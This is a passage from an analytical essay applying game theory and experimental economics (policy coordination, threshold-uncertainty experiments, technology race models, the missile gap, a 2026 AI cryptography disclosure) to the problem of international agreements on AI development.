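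Frankel and Rockett (1988), in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree*, reached a less expected result. Governments that believe different economic models can usually still find a package that each of them likes, but the package may make them worse off. Their working paper, Frankel and Rockett (1986), in *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model*, describes the method in detail. In its simplest version, the United States and "Europe", which stands for the other industrialised countries, each control their own money supply. Each wants to keep its output and its current account, roughly its balance of trade and income with other countries, close to target. Each tries to minimise

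W = y² + ωx²

where *y* is the distance of output from its target, *x* is the same for the current account, and ω is the weight on the second goal.

Frankel and Rockett first calculated what each government would do alone, given the other's policy. They then modelled a negotiation by choosing the policy package that maximised the product of the gains the two governments expected under their own models. Finally, they calculated what the package would really do if a particular model were true. They used eight leading economic models. Any of the eight could represent American beliefs, European beliefs or the truth, so there were 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations.

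Coordination helped the United States in 289 of the 512 combinations of American, European and true models, hurt it in 206 and had no perceptible effect in 17. This count makes coordination look somewhat better than it should, because it includes cases where a government happens to hold the true model and so never accepts a package that harms it. In the 336 combinations where all three models were different, the United States gained in 168 and lost in 156. The published version used ten models and found that the United States gained in 546 of 1,000 combinations.

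In one case, the American government believed the Federal Reserve's model and Europe believed the model of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They agreed to expand their money supplies together. Both would gain if a third model, LINK, was correct, but three of the other models implied that the deal would reduce welfare. Almost the only result common to all the models was that a country's monetary expansion would raise its own output.

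The governments in these simulations reached agreement more easily than A and B because they had more room to adjust. A government that has already chosen the best policy it can achieve alone loses almost nothing by changing it slightly, while a slight change by its partner may bring it a real gain, so both may benefit from exchanging small concessions. A and B could only accept or reject a single limit. If they could vary how high the limit was, how long it lasted and how much access each had to the other's research, they might find a version that both preferred to no agreement.

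The simulations leave out some difficulties that matter for AI, because they assume that each government can see the other's policy and that the parties keep the bargain. Frankel and Rockett suggest that disagreement about theory may do most of its harm by weakening enforcement, since a government that expects little from an agreement will do little to enforce it. They cite Richard Cooper's history of public health, in which states first proposed cooperation against disease early in the nineteenth century. Experts disputed whether travellers carried diseases between countries, and states did not cooperate until the experts reached a consensus around 1900.

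The near-even odds come from a particular set of economic models, so they don't measure the chance that an AI agreement would do harm. But the same reasoning applies to such agreements. Two governments might sign a compute ceiling for different reasons, both mistaken, and the ceiling might delay useful medicines while better algorithms produced the dangerous abilities anyway.

Other economists were more hopeful. Ghosh and Masson (1988), in *International Policy Coordination in a World with Model Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about the true model gives governments another reason to coordinate, provided they recognise that they cannot know which model is true. Ghosh and Ghosh (1991), in *Does model uncertainty really preclude international policy coordination?*, supported this with 11 global models. The findings differ largely because Frankel and Rockett assume in their simulations that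 each government is certain of its model, whereas Ghosh and Masson assume that policymakers weigh a range of possibilities.

According to *Model Uncertainty, Learning, and the Gains from Coordination*, active policy can cause large losses, coordinated or not, if governments hold the wrong model and never correct it, but coordinated policy does best when they learn from results. Frankel and Rockett had doubted that governments would learn fast enough to converge on one model, partly because reality might change too quickly. That doubt is stronger for AI than for the economies of the 1980s. Looking back over three decades in *International Coordination*, Frankel (2015) still judged that differing models may matter as much as the failure to cooperate.

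### The veil of uncertainty

Some scholars argue that ignorance about the future can make agreement easier. James Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan developed this idea, known as the "veil of uncertainty," for constitutions. People who do not know where they will end up under a rule have a reason to choose one they could accept from any position. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, proposed a theory of "institutional bargaining" to explain why states set up joint rules for some cross-border problems and not for others. He later applied the veil of uncertainty to environmental agreements.

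Suppose either of two countries might be the first to develop a valuable AI-designed medicine. If the discoverer keeps the medicine to itself, it gains 100 and the other country gains nothing. If they agree in advance to share it, more patients receive it and each country gains 60. When both put their chance of discovery at one half, each expects to gain 50 without the agreement and 60 with it, so both sign. Once one country has made the discovery, it would rather keep 100 than accept 60, so the two can agree only while they don't know who will win.

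Kolstad derives a similar result for pollution. In his model, two countries can each pay to reduce a shared pollutant, and each will benefit by an unknown amount. He measures the difficulty of agreement by the payment that would persuade a reluctant country to accept the plan with the highest total gain. If their costs are equal, neither country needs a payment before the benefits are known, because each expects the same benefit. Once the benefits are known, one country needs a payment if its benefit is less than about 71% of the other's. Kolstad assumes that every level of benefit is equally likely, in which case this happens about 71% of the time. He concludes that states should try to agree early, before they learn who the winners are.

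Na and Shin (1998) found that an agreement among three countries was stable while all three had the same expectations, but could collapse once they learned their positions. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, report that later papers confirmed this negative view of learning. They call the finding intriguing, given that governments were spending heavily on research to reduce uncertainty.

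These results depend on the countries having equal prospects at the start. In the medicine example, the agreement fails if either country puts its chance of discovery above 60%. A country that puts it at 70% expects 70 without the agreement, so it refuses to share. The agreement also fails if both countries put their chances at 65%, although they cannot both be right. Kolstad's model has the same problem when the countries expect unequal benefits. If one expects 0.3 and the other 0.8, on his scale from 0 to 1, the first needs a payment of 0.23 to agree, even before anyone has learned anything.

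The veil between the United States and China is therefore probably thin when it comes to who will build the strongest models in the next year or two. American companies lead, and if the Chinese government expected to overtake them, it would also have reason to refuse a rule that shared the gains equally. The veil may be thicker over longer periods. A lead of about seven months, which Finke assumes, is weak evidence of who will be ahead in 2040. And if the gains from AI depend mainly on how quickly hospitals and factories adopt it, the country that builds the best models may not benefit most. Leading states might therefore accept rules for sharing medical discoveries made many years from now but reject a limit on next year's models.

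Countries can also use scientific uncertainty to hide their interest in who gains and who pays, as Helm (1998) showed with a simple model in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*. Helm used the model to interpret the negotiations over the first Sulphur Protocol against acid rain. It drops the usual assumption that all parties start from the same probabilities, which seemed especially doubtful among countries with different cultures and scientific traditions. If countries can honestly disagree about the probabilities, it is hard to show that one of them chose its estimate out of self-interest.

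A government that expects to win an AI race could call for more research before any agreement, and its partners could not easily tell whether it was being cautious or stalling. Proposing to share the gains equally might help them find out. A government that had no idea who would win should find this attractive. Refusal would suggest that it expected to win, though it might also refuse because it doubted the others would keep their word.

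## When nobody knows where the danger line lies

Governments can agree that AI might cause a catastrophe that would harm them all, and still fail to prevent it because nobody knows how much restraint would be enough. Agreement on the general danger is fairly broad. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments declared that many of AI's risks are inherently international and best addressed through cooperation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites this declaration and describes the situation as a prisoners' dilemma. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

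There is much less agreement on which level of capability would be too dangerous. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements on such thresholds. They generally wanted several kinds of threshold, but were divided on how to set them, how many there should be and what role training compute should play. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discussions at the AI Action Summit did not even settle how to measure the thresholds.

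Climate negotiators have a similar problem, since the polar ice sheets may collapse beyond some concentration of carbon dioxide that nobody can specify. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used a model and two laboratory experiments to study how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation. Neither these experiments nor the later ones that built on them were about AI, so their results apply to AI only by analogy.

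### Why a blurred line deters less

In the model, each country can cut its emissions cheaply up to a point and must then use a more expensive method, which costs *cB* per unit. Each unit that any country cuts gives every country a small benefit *b*. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country loses a large amount *X*. Nobody knows the threshold, but everyone knows it is equally likely to be anywhere between *Qmin* and *Qmax*.

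Suppose every country is doing its share of *Qmax*, the most that could be needed, and one of them considers doing one unit less. It would save *cB*, give up *b*, and raise the chance of catastrophe by 1/(Qmax − Qmin). It therefore has reason to keep to its share only if

X / (Qmax − Qmin) ≥ cB − b

which means that the range of possible thresholds can be no wider than

φ = X / (cB − b)

In the experiments, *X* was €15, *cB* was €1 and *b* was €0.05, so φ was about 15.8. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a player who holds back one unit saves €0.95 but adds €1.50 to the expected loss. If it lies between 140 and 160, the expected loss rises by only €0.75, so the player gains by holding back. If it lies between 100 and 200, the expected loss rises by €0.15.

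The players are in a coordination game when the range of possible danger lines is narrower than φ, and in a prisoners' dilemma when it is wider. With a range of 100 to 200, a unit that costs €1 is worth 20 cents to the player who pays for it and €2 to a group of ten. The catastrophe is as severe as before, but one player's effort is now unlikely to determine whether it happens.

### Two experiments in Magdeburg

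For the first experiment, described in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. The instructions did not mention the climate. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

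Ten groups knew that each player would lose €15 unless the group bought 150 chips. Eight of them succeeded, and in each of the other two a single player had broken a pledge. A second set of ten groups knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all of them succeeded. In a third set, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. Only one of these ten groups lowered its risk of the loss at all, to 93%. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, three of ten groups lowered their risk, to 91%, 86% and 80%.

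Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher group targets than the others. On average, their groups proposed 166 chips and pledged 158, but bought only 77. Groups that knew both the threshold and the loss proposed 152 and bought 151. Many players facing an unknown threshold stopped after their ten cheap chips. If everyone does this, each player loses the full €15 and ends with only the €20 set aside to cover losses. If they had all bought every chip, each would have been guaranteed €10 more than that.

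The experiment found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but it did not test what happens when people are unsure whether the loss is larger than the gain from defecting. A player who bought nothing, while the others each bought 15 chips, would have been €5.25 better off before the penalty. The smallest possible penalty was €10, so the players had reason to cooperate whatever the loss turned out to be.

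In the second experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range to test whether cooperation would break down near 15.8, as the model predicts. They reported results for 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
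|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was slightly wider, at 140 to 160, every group suffered the catastrophe. The break was sharp, as the model predicted, although players beyond it gave more than the zero that pure self-interest would imply. The figures for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of 2012, so these two rows probably come from the same groups and are not a replication.

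Other researchers have not always found such a collapse. Economists in Vienna ran a similar game, but the more expensive chips cost half as much as in Magdeburg and there were no practice rounds. When contributions were added together, as they were in Magdeburg, an uncertain threshold made no significant difference, perhaps because the players mostly kept their pledges. McBride (2009) tested the theory that wider uncertainty reduces contributions when the shared good is worth little but increases them when it is worth a lot. The experiment gave the theory only limited support, but people contributed more when they thought their own contribution was more likely to be decisive.

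### Unknown odds and repeated decisions

The Magdeburg players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Nobody could give AI negotiators such odds. Their position is closer to what economists call ambiguity, in which the probabilities are unknown. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) compared the two conditions in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. They gave each of 180 students €40 and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, they lost 90% of their remaining money.

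When groups knew the threshold was €120, all ten reached it, paying €121.20 on average. When it was equally likely to be anything from €0 to €240, groups paid €101.40 on average. To create ambiguity, the researchers had a student in another room distribute 52 balls among the possible thresholds however they liked, and nobody else saw the result before the end. The average payment fell to €83, with groups ranging from €26 to €118.

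Part of this decline was in the group's interest. With equal odds, the best total for the group was €100, because players who pay in more have less left to protect. The average group paid about that much, although the researchers' analysis predicted that players who cared only about their own payoff would pay in at most €40 as a group. Groups may have paid more than predicted because players in a repeated game can watch one another. Groups that paid more in the first round also paid more in later rounds, while their proposals predicted little when the threshold was ambiguous. Asked afterwards, 40% of the players under ambiguity said they had paid less than they planned because others had paid little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold.

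When nobody knows where the danger line lies, an early sacrifice by a leading state, such as delaying a training run, may persuade other states more than an ambitious joint declaration.

### Warnings that come late

Better science might narrow the range of possible thresholds during negotiations. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether this would help by having 240 people play the ten-round game with thresholds from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed.

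Groups that knew the threshold from the start had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and groups that stayed uncertain had a 42% chance. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 made no real difference (38%), while one that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%. The narrower warning clearly increased payments, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement in their chance of success was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups given the narrower warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each player just $2 more than a fair share of the expected threshold.

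The 42% looks much better than the near-zero results in Magdeburg, and Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty does less harm when people play repeatedly. But part of the gap arises because the range here started at zero, so every dollar added some safety, whereas in Magdeburg the first 100 chips added none.

A warning may also reveal that the threshold is higher than expected. In a larger experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell told some groups halfway through that the expected threshold was 150 tokens rather than 100. These groups then paid much more, but only 28% to 36% of them reached 150, not significantly better than the 28% among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the beginning. Even knowing the threshold did not guarantee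 success, since every group reached a known threshold of 100, which took half of its money, but only 64% reached a known threshold of 150, which took three quarters.

For AI, it would be hard to produce a warning as precise as the helpful one, which placed the threshold within 10% of its expected value. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 was far wider, even though that model already existed. If the danger began at a particular time horizon, then with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would go from 10% below that point to 10% above it in about a month, which is very little time to negotiate. The comparison is rough, because the laboratory percentages describe contributions rather than capabilities.

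States could pay for research to find the line sooner. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) lists the spread of AI among the problems with this structure, alongside climate change and pandemics. In its model, each member of a group can pay to learn the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. Cheap information makes groups more successful, but expensive information makes them less so. Knowing the threshold helps a member only if it prompts a useful contribution or prevents a wasted one, so it is never worth more to them than the contribution itself. When those who pay share what they learn with their group, cooperation takes hold at lower levels of risk, but false information spreading through a network undermines it. On this reasoning, a government would fund research into the danger line for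 its own benefit only if the research cost much less than the restraint the findings might justify.

### How far the analogy reaches

The parallel with AI is closest in how a single government would reason. Delaying for six months would bring it a definite loss, but if the danger could begin anywhere in a wide range of capabilities, the delay would only slightly reduce the chance of reaching the danger. The government might sincerely endorse a common goal, pledge somewhat less than the goal requires and then do less than it pledged, as the students did.

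But the model also implies that a large enough loss can sustain cooperation even when the range of possible thresholds is wide. If the penalty in Magdeburg had been €150 instead of €15, φ would have been about 158, and players should have cooperated even with thresholds from 100 to 200. A government that expects uncontrolled AI to end in extinction therefore has good reason to hold back even if it is very unsure where the line lies, while one that expects a serious but manageable accident does not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation in the laboratory, but it could determine whether governments cooperate on AI, because they may disagree about whether the loss would exceed the gains.

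AI also has fewer leading players than climate change negotiations do, which may help. If two players had faced the same total stakes as the ten students, each would have stood to lose €75 and to gain 25 cents per chip. φ would then have been 100, just large enough for cooperation with the widest range. Having fewer players helps in this way only when the harm is divided among them, as economic damage is. If a catastrophe killed everyone, each state's loss would be the same however many other states there were.

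A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one country can make up for another by cutting more. With AI, if a single developer can cross the danger line for everyone, extra caution elsewhere may achieve nothing. Each party's own restraint then matters more. If each of ten players must reach a threshold somewhere between 10 and 20 chips, a player who gives one chip less raises the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points, compared with one point in the Magdeburg game. Each party also depends more on the others. The economists in Vienna tested this version too, and found that groups did well when they knew the threshold and almost always failed when they didn't, because with ten players somebody was very likely to fall short. Two or three states might do better, but only until developers in other countries came close enough to the line to cross it themselves.

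The largest difference is the possible reward for approaching the line. A student who held back chips gained at most a few euros, while the state that builds the most powerful AI might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to pause work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) or to race to build it at a 15% risk of catastrophe.

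In a simplified version, the choice depends on the size of the loss. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −*C* to both sides. If both states pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5. Suppose that a state that races while the other pauses is sure to get there first. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* to that state, which is better than pausing if *C* is below about 2.3. Above that, each state would rather pause as long as the other does. But if the other races, pausing would give up the chance of winning without removing the risk, so both may end up racing out of mistrust.

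Roussel and colleagues also find this coordination problem in their fuller model, along with cases in which both states pause whatever the other does, both race, or only the weaker one races. In the model, uncertainty can also favour restraint. When states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, neither can count on winning, so pausing becomes rational in more cases. But this is uncertainty about the prize. Both states know that racing carries a 15% risk, and real governments lack that kind of figure.

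Governments might not need to find the line if they stay where they are. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) models several users who share a resource, such as a freshwater reservoir that salt water will ruin if the level falls too low. The users don't know the critical level, but they know that their present use is safe. If present use is valuable enough, no user gains by taking more while the others hold steady, so restraint can last without anyone locating the threshold. Otherwise, the users take more, and often too much, because each keeps the gains while all of them share the risk. If they take more and no harm follows, they learn only that the new level is safe, not how close the threshold now is.

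For AI, this suggests that the case for stopping at the level of existing models grows stronger as those models become more useful, because states would have more to lose by going on. But the present level of AI capability is less clearly safe than a reservoir's present water level, because existing models may have undiscovered dangerous abilities. A compute ceiling alone would also not keep capabilities at that level, and each state would need to know that the others had stopped.

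## Not knowing what rivals can do

A state that stops training larger models will want proof that its rivals have stopped too, and those rivals may have reasons to mislead it. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how private information can lead two states to fight even when a peaceful settlement would leave both better off. His argument also applies to a technology race.

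Suppose two states can either share gains from AI worth 100 or each spend 10 to race for all of them. State A has a 70% chance of winning. If both know this, A expects 60 from racing and B expects 20, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 60 and 80. But if B thinks A's chance is only 40%, B expects 50 from racing and will let A have at most 50. A still insists on at least 60, so they race and together waste 20.

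A would like to correct B's mistake, but B knows that a weaker A would make the same claim. A may be unwilling to prove its claim because doing so would weaken its position. To show that its model can break into B's power grid, for example, A would have to reveal a flaw that B could then fix. At other times A may prefer to hide its strength, so that B does not work harder to catch up. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) argued that states keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely.

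A may not know its own strength either, because its companies' AI models may have abilities that testing has not yet revealed. At first this could make a deal easier, as the veil of uncertainty does. If both states put A's chance of winning at 50%, each expects 40 from racing, and an equal split satisfies both. But if A discovers after signing that its chance is really 70%, racing is worth 60 to A and the deal only 50, so A has a reason to leave.

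Honest statements can also turn out to be false. A government might assure a rival that its own models cannot help design a pathogen, and better testing might later show that they can. The rival could not easily tell whether the government had lied or made a mistake.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled how knowledge of a rival's capabilities affects the risk of disaster. Two states race to build a powerful but dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each has a research capability *x*, which the model picks at random between zero and a maximum, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is

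k = x − s

Better performance makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it. State 1 wins with probability

P₁ = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where *m* is decisiveness, or how far a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 98% if it is 20.

The winner then puts the technology to use. With probability *s* all goes well, and otherwise a disaster hits both states. A state's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a safe victory by its rival 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. If η is 0.9, losing to a careful rival is worth only 0.1, which is little better than a disaster. State 1 therefore chooses its safety level to maximise

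U₁ = s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂

More safety makes its own victory more valuable but less likely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capabilities (unknown), each state knows only its own (private), or each state knows both its own and its rival's (public).

The public case is easiest to work out when decisiveness is so high that the better performer always wins. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already studied this extreme in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and the newer model gives the same results there. If the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by Δ, the leader chooses

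s = min(1, Δ/η)

With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.33, or a 67% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.8 gives 0.89, or an 11% chance.

If the leader in the first case were any more cautious, the laggard would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake it. At the leader's current level of caution, the laggard would have to cut its safety to about 0.03 to catch up, so winning would be worth only about 0.03 to it. Letting the leader win is worth about the same (0.1 × 0.33).

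One unit of capability in the model equals the performance that a state gives up by moving from no safety to full safety, so a lead in months can be converted into the model's units. If full safety would delay an AI project by a year, the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes would be a Δ of 0.58, and the leader's safety would be 0.65. If the delay were only six months, the same lead would be enough for the leader to be completely safe. Nobody knows how long full safety would delay an advanced AI project, so even an accurate estimate of the lead would not show how dangerous the race was.

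### What disclosure does to the race

When each state knows only its own capability, the formulas for the same extreme give a safety level of x/(1 + η), capped at 1. Two hypothetical pairs of states, again with η at 0.9, show that disclosure can have opposite effects.

| Capabilities of the two states | Leader's safety if each knows only its own | Leader's safety if both know both |
|---|---|---|
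| 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Close rivals become far more reckless once they learn how close they are, while a clear leader learns that it has time to be careful. Which effect is stronger across all possible pairs depends on decisiveness, *m*. In a simulation with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure lowered the risk of disaster when *m* was below about 6 and raised it when *m* was higher. When *m* is 6, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. At lower values of *m*, luck matters more and a state gains less by cutting corners, so even close rivals become more careful, and their safety rises faster when capabilities are public than when they are private. With η at 0.9, two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 0.11 if *m* is 20 and 0.44 if it is 5.

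In the model, the risk of disaster is never higher when neither state knows its own capability than when each knows only its own. A state that does not know its own capability is as likely to be behind as ahead, and cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it. With the simulation's values and decisiveness at its extreme, the formulas imply a 20% chance of disaster when neither state knows its own capability and about 49% when each knows only its own.

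These figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness matters just as much, for example because both sides run dangerous tests along the way, the chance of disaster under mutual ignorance rises from 20% to 56%. Caution still slows each state down just as much, but it does less to make that state's own victory safe.

The uncertainty here is about a state's research strength, not how dangerous the technology is. Both states know exactly how much each unit of safety reduces the chance of disaster, so the result gives governments no reason to stay ignorant of AI's dangers. In practice, governments often learn about both at once, since a test of a model's hacking ability shows what the model could do to others and how strong its developer is. A government might want to share the first finding and hide the second, but sharing the test result would reveal both.

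The states in the model also cannot make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that when states can make agreements, information can help them make their own restraint depend on their rival's. Close rivals who would otherwise race harder after learning each other's capabilities might instead negotiate a joint slowdown, because each could see that it was unlikely to win easily.

It is uncertain how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when states think that progress will be fast and predictable, as it became in the later stages of atomic research. They also warn that unfounded hype can make a race more dangerous by convincing states that small leads matter. Their example was excitement about language models in 2023, when surveyed experts still thought that human-level AI was decades away. Rapid progress since then has weakened the example.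 The steady growth in METR's time horizons may now give governments good reason to expect that more investment will bring more capability. In their model, that belief makes disclosure between close rivals more dangerous.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tried to exploit its rival's ignorance in the 1950s, when both superpowers were developing intercontinental ballistic missiles. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would believe it was far behind, give up the race and accept their demands.

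The United States sped up its missile build-up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, American officials learned that it had 4, while the United States had 40. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this build-up by credibly sharing how many missiles it really had.

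Mistaken estimates may explain the early growth, but nearly all the growth came after 1961, when the United States knew it was ahead. The estimates can't explain that later growth unless they had started a programme that was hard to stop. The case also concerns the number of missiles each side built, whereas the model is about shortcuts on safety. It is better evidence that a bluff can backfire than that accurate information would have ended the race.

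The launch of the satellite Sputnik, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, gave the United States real proof of Soviet ability. The United States put its own satellite into orbit about four months later, much as the model predicts for close rivals who learn how close they are. Publishing an AI model's parameters is more like Sputnik than the boast, because foreign experts can run the AI model themselves, whereas they would have to take a government's word about a secret breakthrough.

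### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

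The companies told the US government first. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of a discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not say which algorithms it affected. Neither the companies' statement nor Whitehouse's reported remarks mention a briefing for China, Russia or the European Union.

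Governments that received no briefing could still infer a lot. Whitehouse said that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, and the companies had said that it did not involve the post-quantum standards, so foreign researchers knew roughly where to look. Two companies had succeeded separately, which suggests that a third with similar models might too. Anthropic had also shown publicly that the general approach worked. Its July paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), described an AI-discovered attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time.

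A rival would most want to know whether the United States can already read its messages, and the public evidence is mixed. US agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But Axios reported that AI companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute (relayed by Constantin, 2026, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*).

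If that report is right, the companies have private information about their methods, but perhaps nobody knows how far those methods would go with more compute. Even a completely candid American official could not have told China exactly what the United States was able to do.

Continuing the research would be the usual way to find out what AI can do in cryptography, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI-powered work in the field at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic's pause began in October. The sources also said the NSA was considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant findings.

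The NSA's job includes breaking foreign codes, and foreign governments have no obvious way to verify the pause. They could see it as restraint, or as a sign that the agency wants to keep the most useful discoveries for itself. The channel for AI-related incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September might not cover a secret discovery, since such a discovery would not be an accident.

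Any country can defend itself well without trusting its rivals by adopting the public post-quantum standards, and it doesn't need to know which older algorithms are weak. This protects future messages, but not those an adversary has already recorded. A state that suspects its rival has a new AI-designed weapon might have no comparable defence.

### Whether uncertainty restrains or provokes

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that lasting uncertainty should push states towards cooperation. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no government can be confident of winning, because new algorithms keep upsetting predictions and AI is speeding up its own development. States also cannot be sure what their rivals have already learned or stolen. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical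 American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023.

Even a clear technical lead might not bring victory, since new weapons often perform unexpectedly in war. Drexler is more confident about the long run, when he expects advanced AI to greatly expand what people can design and build. All the major powers could then become much richer and safer without defeating one another, so gambling on dominance would risk a great deal for little extra gain.

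The race model gives this argument some support. Whatever the states know about each other, both generally become more careful when the better performer is less certain to win. But mistrust may still lead both states to race, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the same uncertainty as the main danger. Her essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She argues that when states cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive or offensive, they assume the worst and arm in response. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other. AI may be harder to judge than nuclear forces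 because much of the progress lies in code, data and private computing clusters.

Kreps concludes that moving faster to artificial general intelligence, which she defines as AI able to reason and plan across many fields, might be safer than a long period of ambiguity. This would require governments to be able to follow one another's progress, for example through published evaluations and records of compute use. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could be at a disadvantage. The handling of the cryptographic weaknesses also suggests that secrecy increases as capabilities begin to matter for national security. If so, a faster race would bring less of the openness that her argument depends on.

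Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another essay in the collection, objects to the speed itself. He points out that three leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had policies stating that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. The nearly matched states in the race model behave similarly.

The most serious miscalculation would be an attack to stop a rival's AI programme. Suppose, to simplify, that a successful attack would do the attacker 100 units of harm and that losing the race would do it 1,000. Attacking then looks worthwhile if the chance of losing is above 10%. A fearful government might lower its estimate of that chance from 90% to 30% because of the uncertainty Drexler describes, but 30% is still three times the level at which it would attack. Doubt about who will win therefore restrains a government less when it expects losing to be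 a catastrophe than when it is hoping for victory.

Bas and Coe (2016), whose model Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, studied a strong state with imperfect intelligence about a rival's weapons programme. They found that the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than whether the programme exists. With AI, a single surprising test result could shorten that estimate by months or years.

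The cost of losing may be lower than the example assumes. In the 2025 collection, Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let any state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or defend itself perfectly against them. A nuclear power that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion. If leaders accepted this and put the cost of losing at 200 instead of 1,000, the attack in the example would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing was above 50%. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, and leaders may fear a disarming attack even if one is technically impossible.

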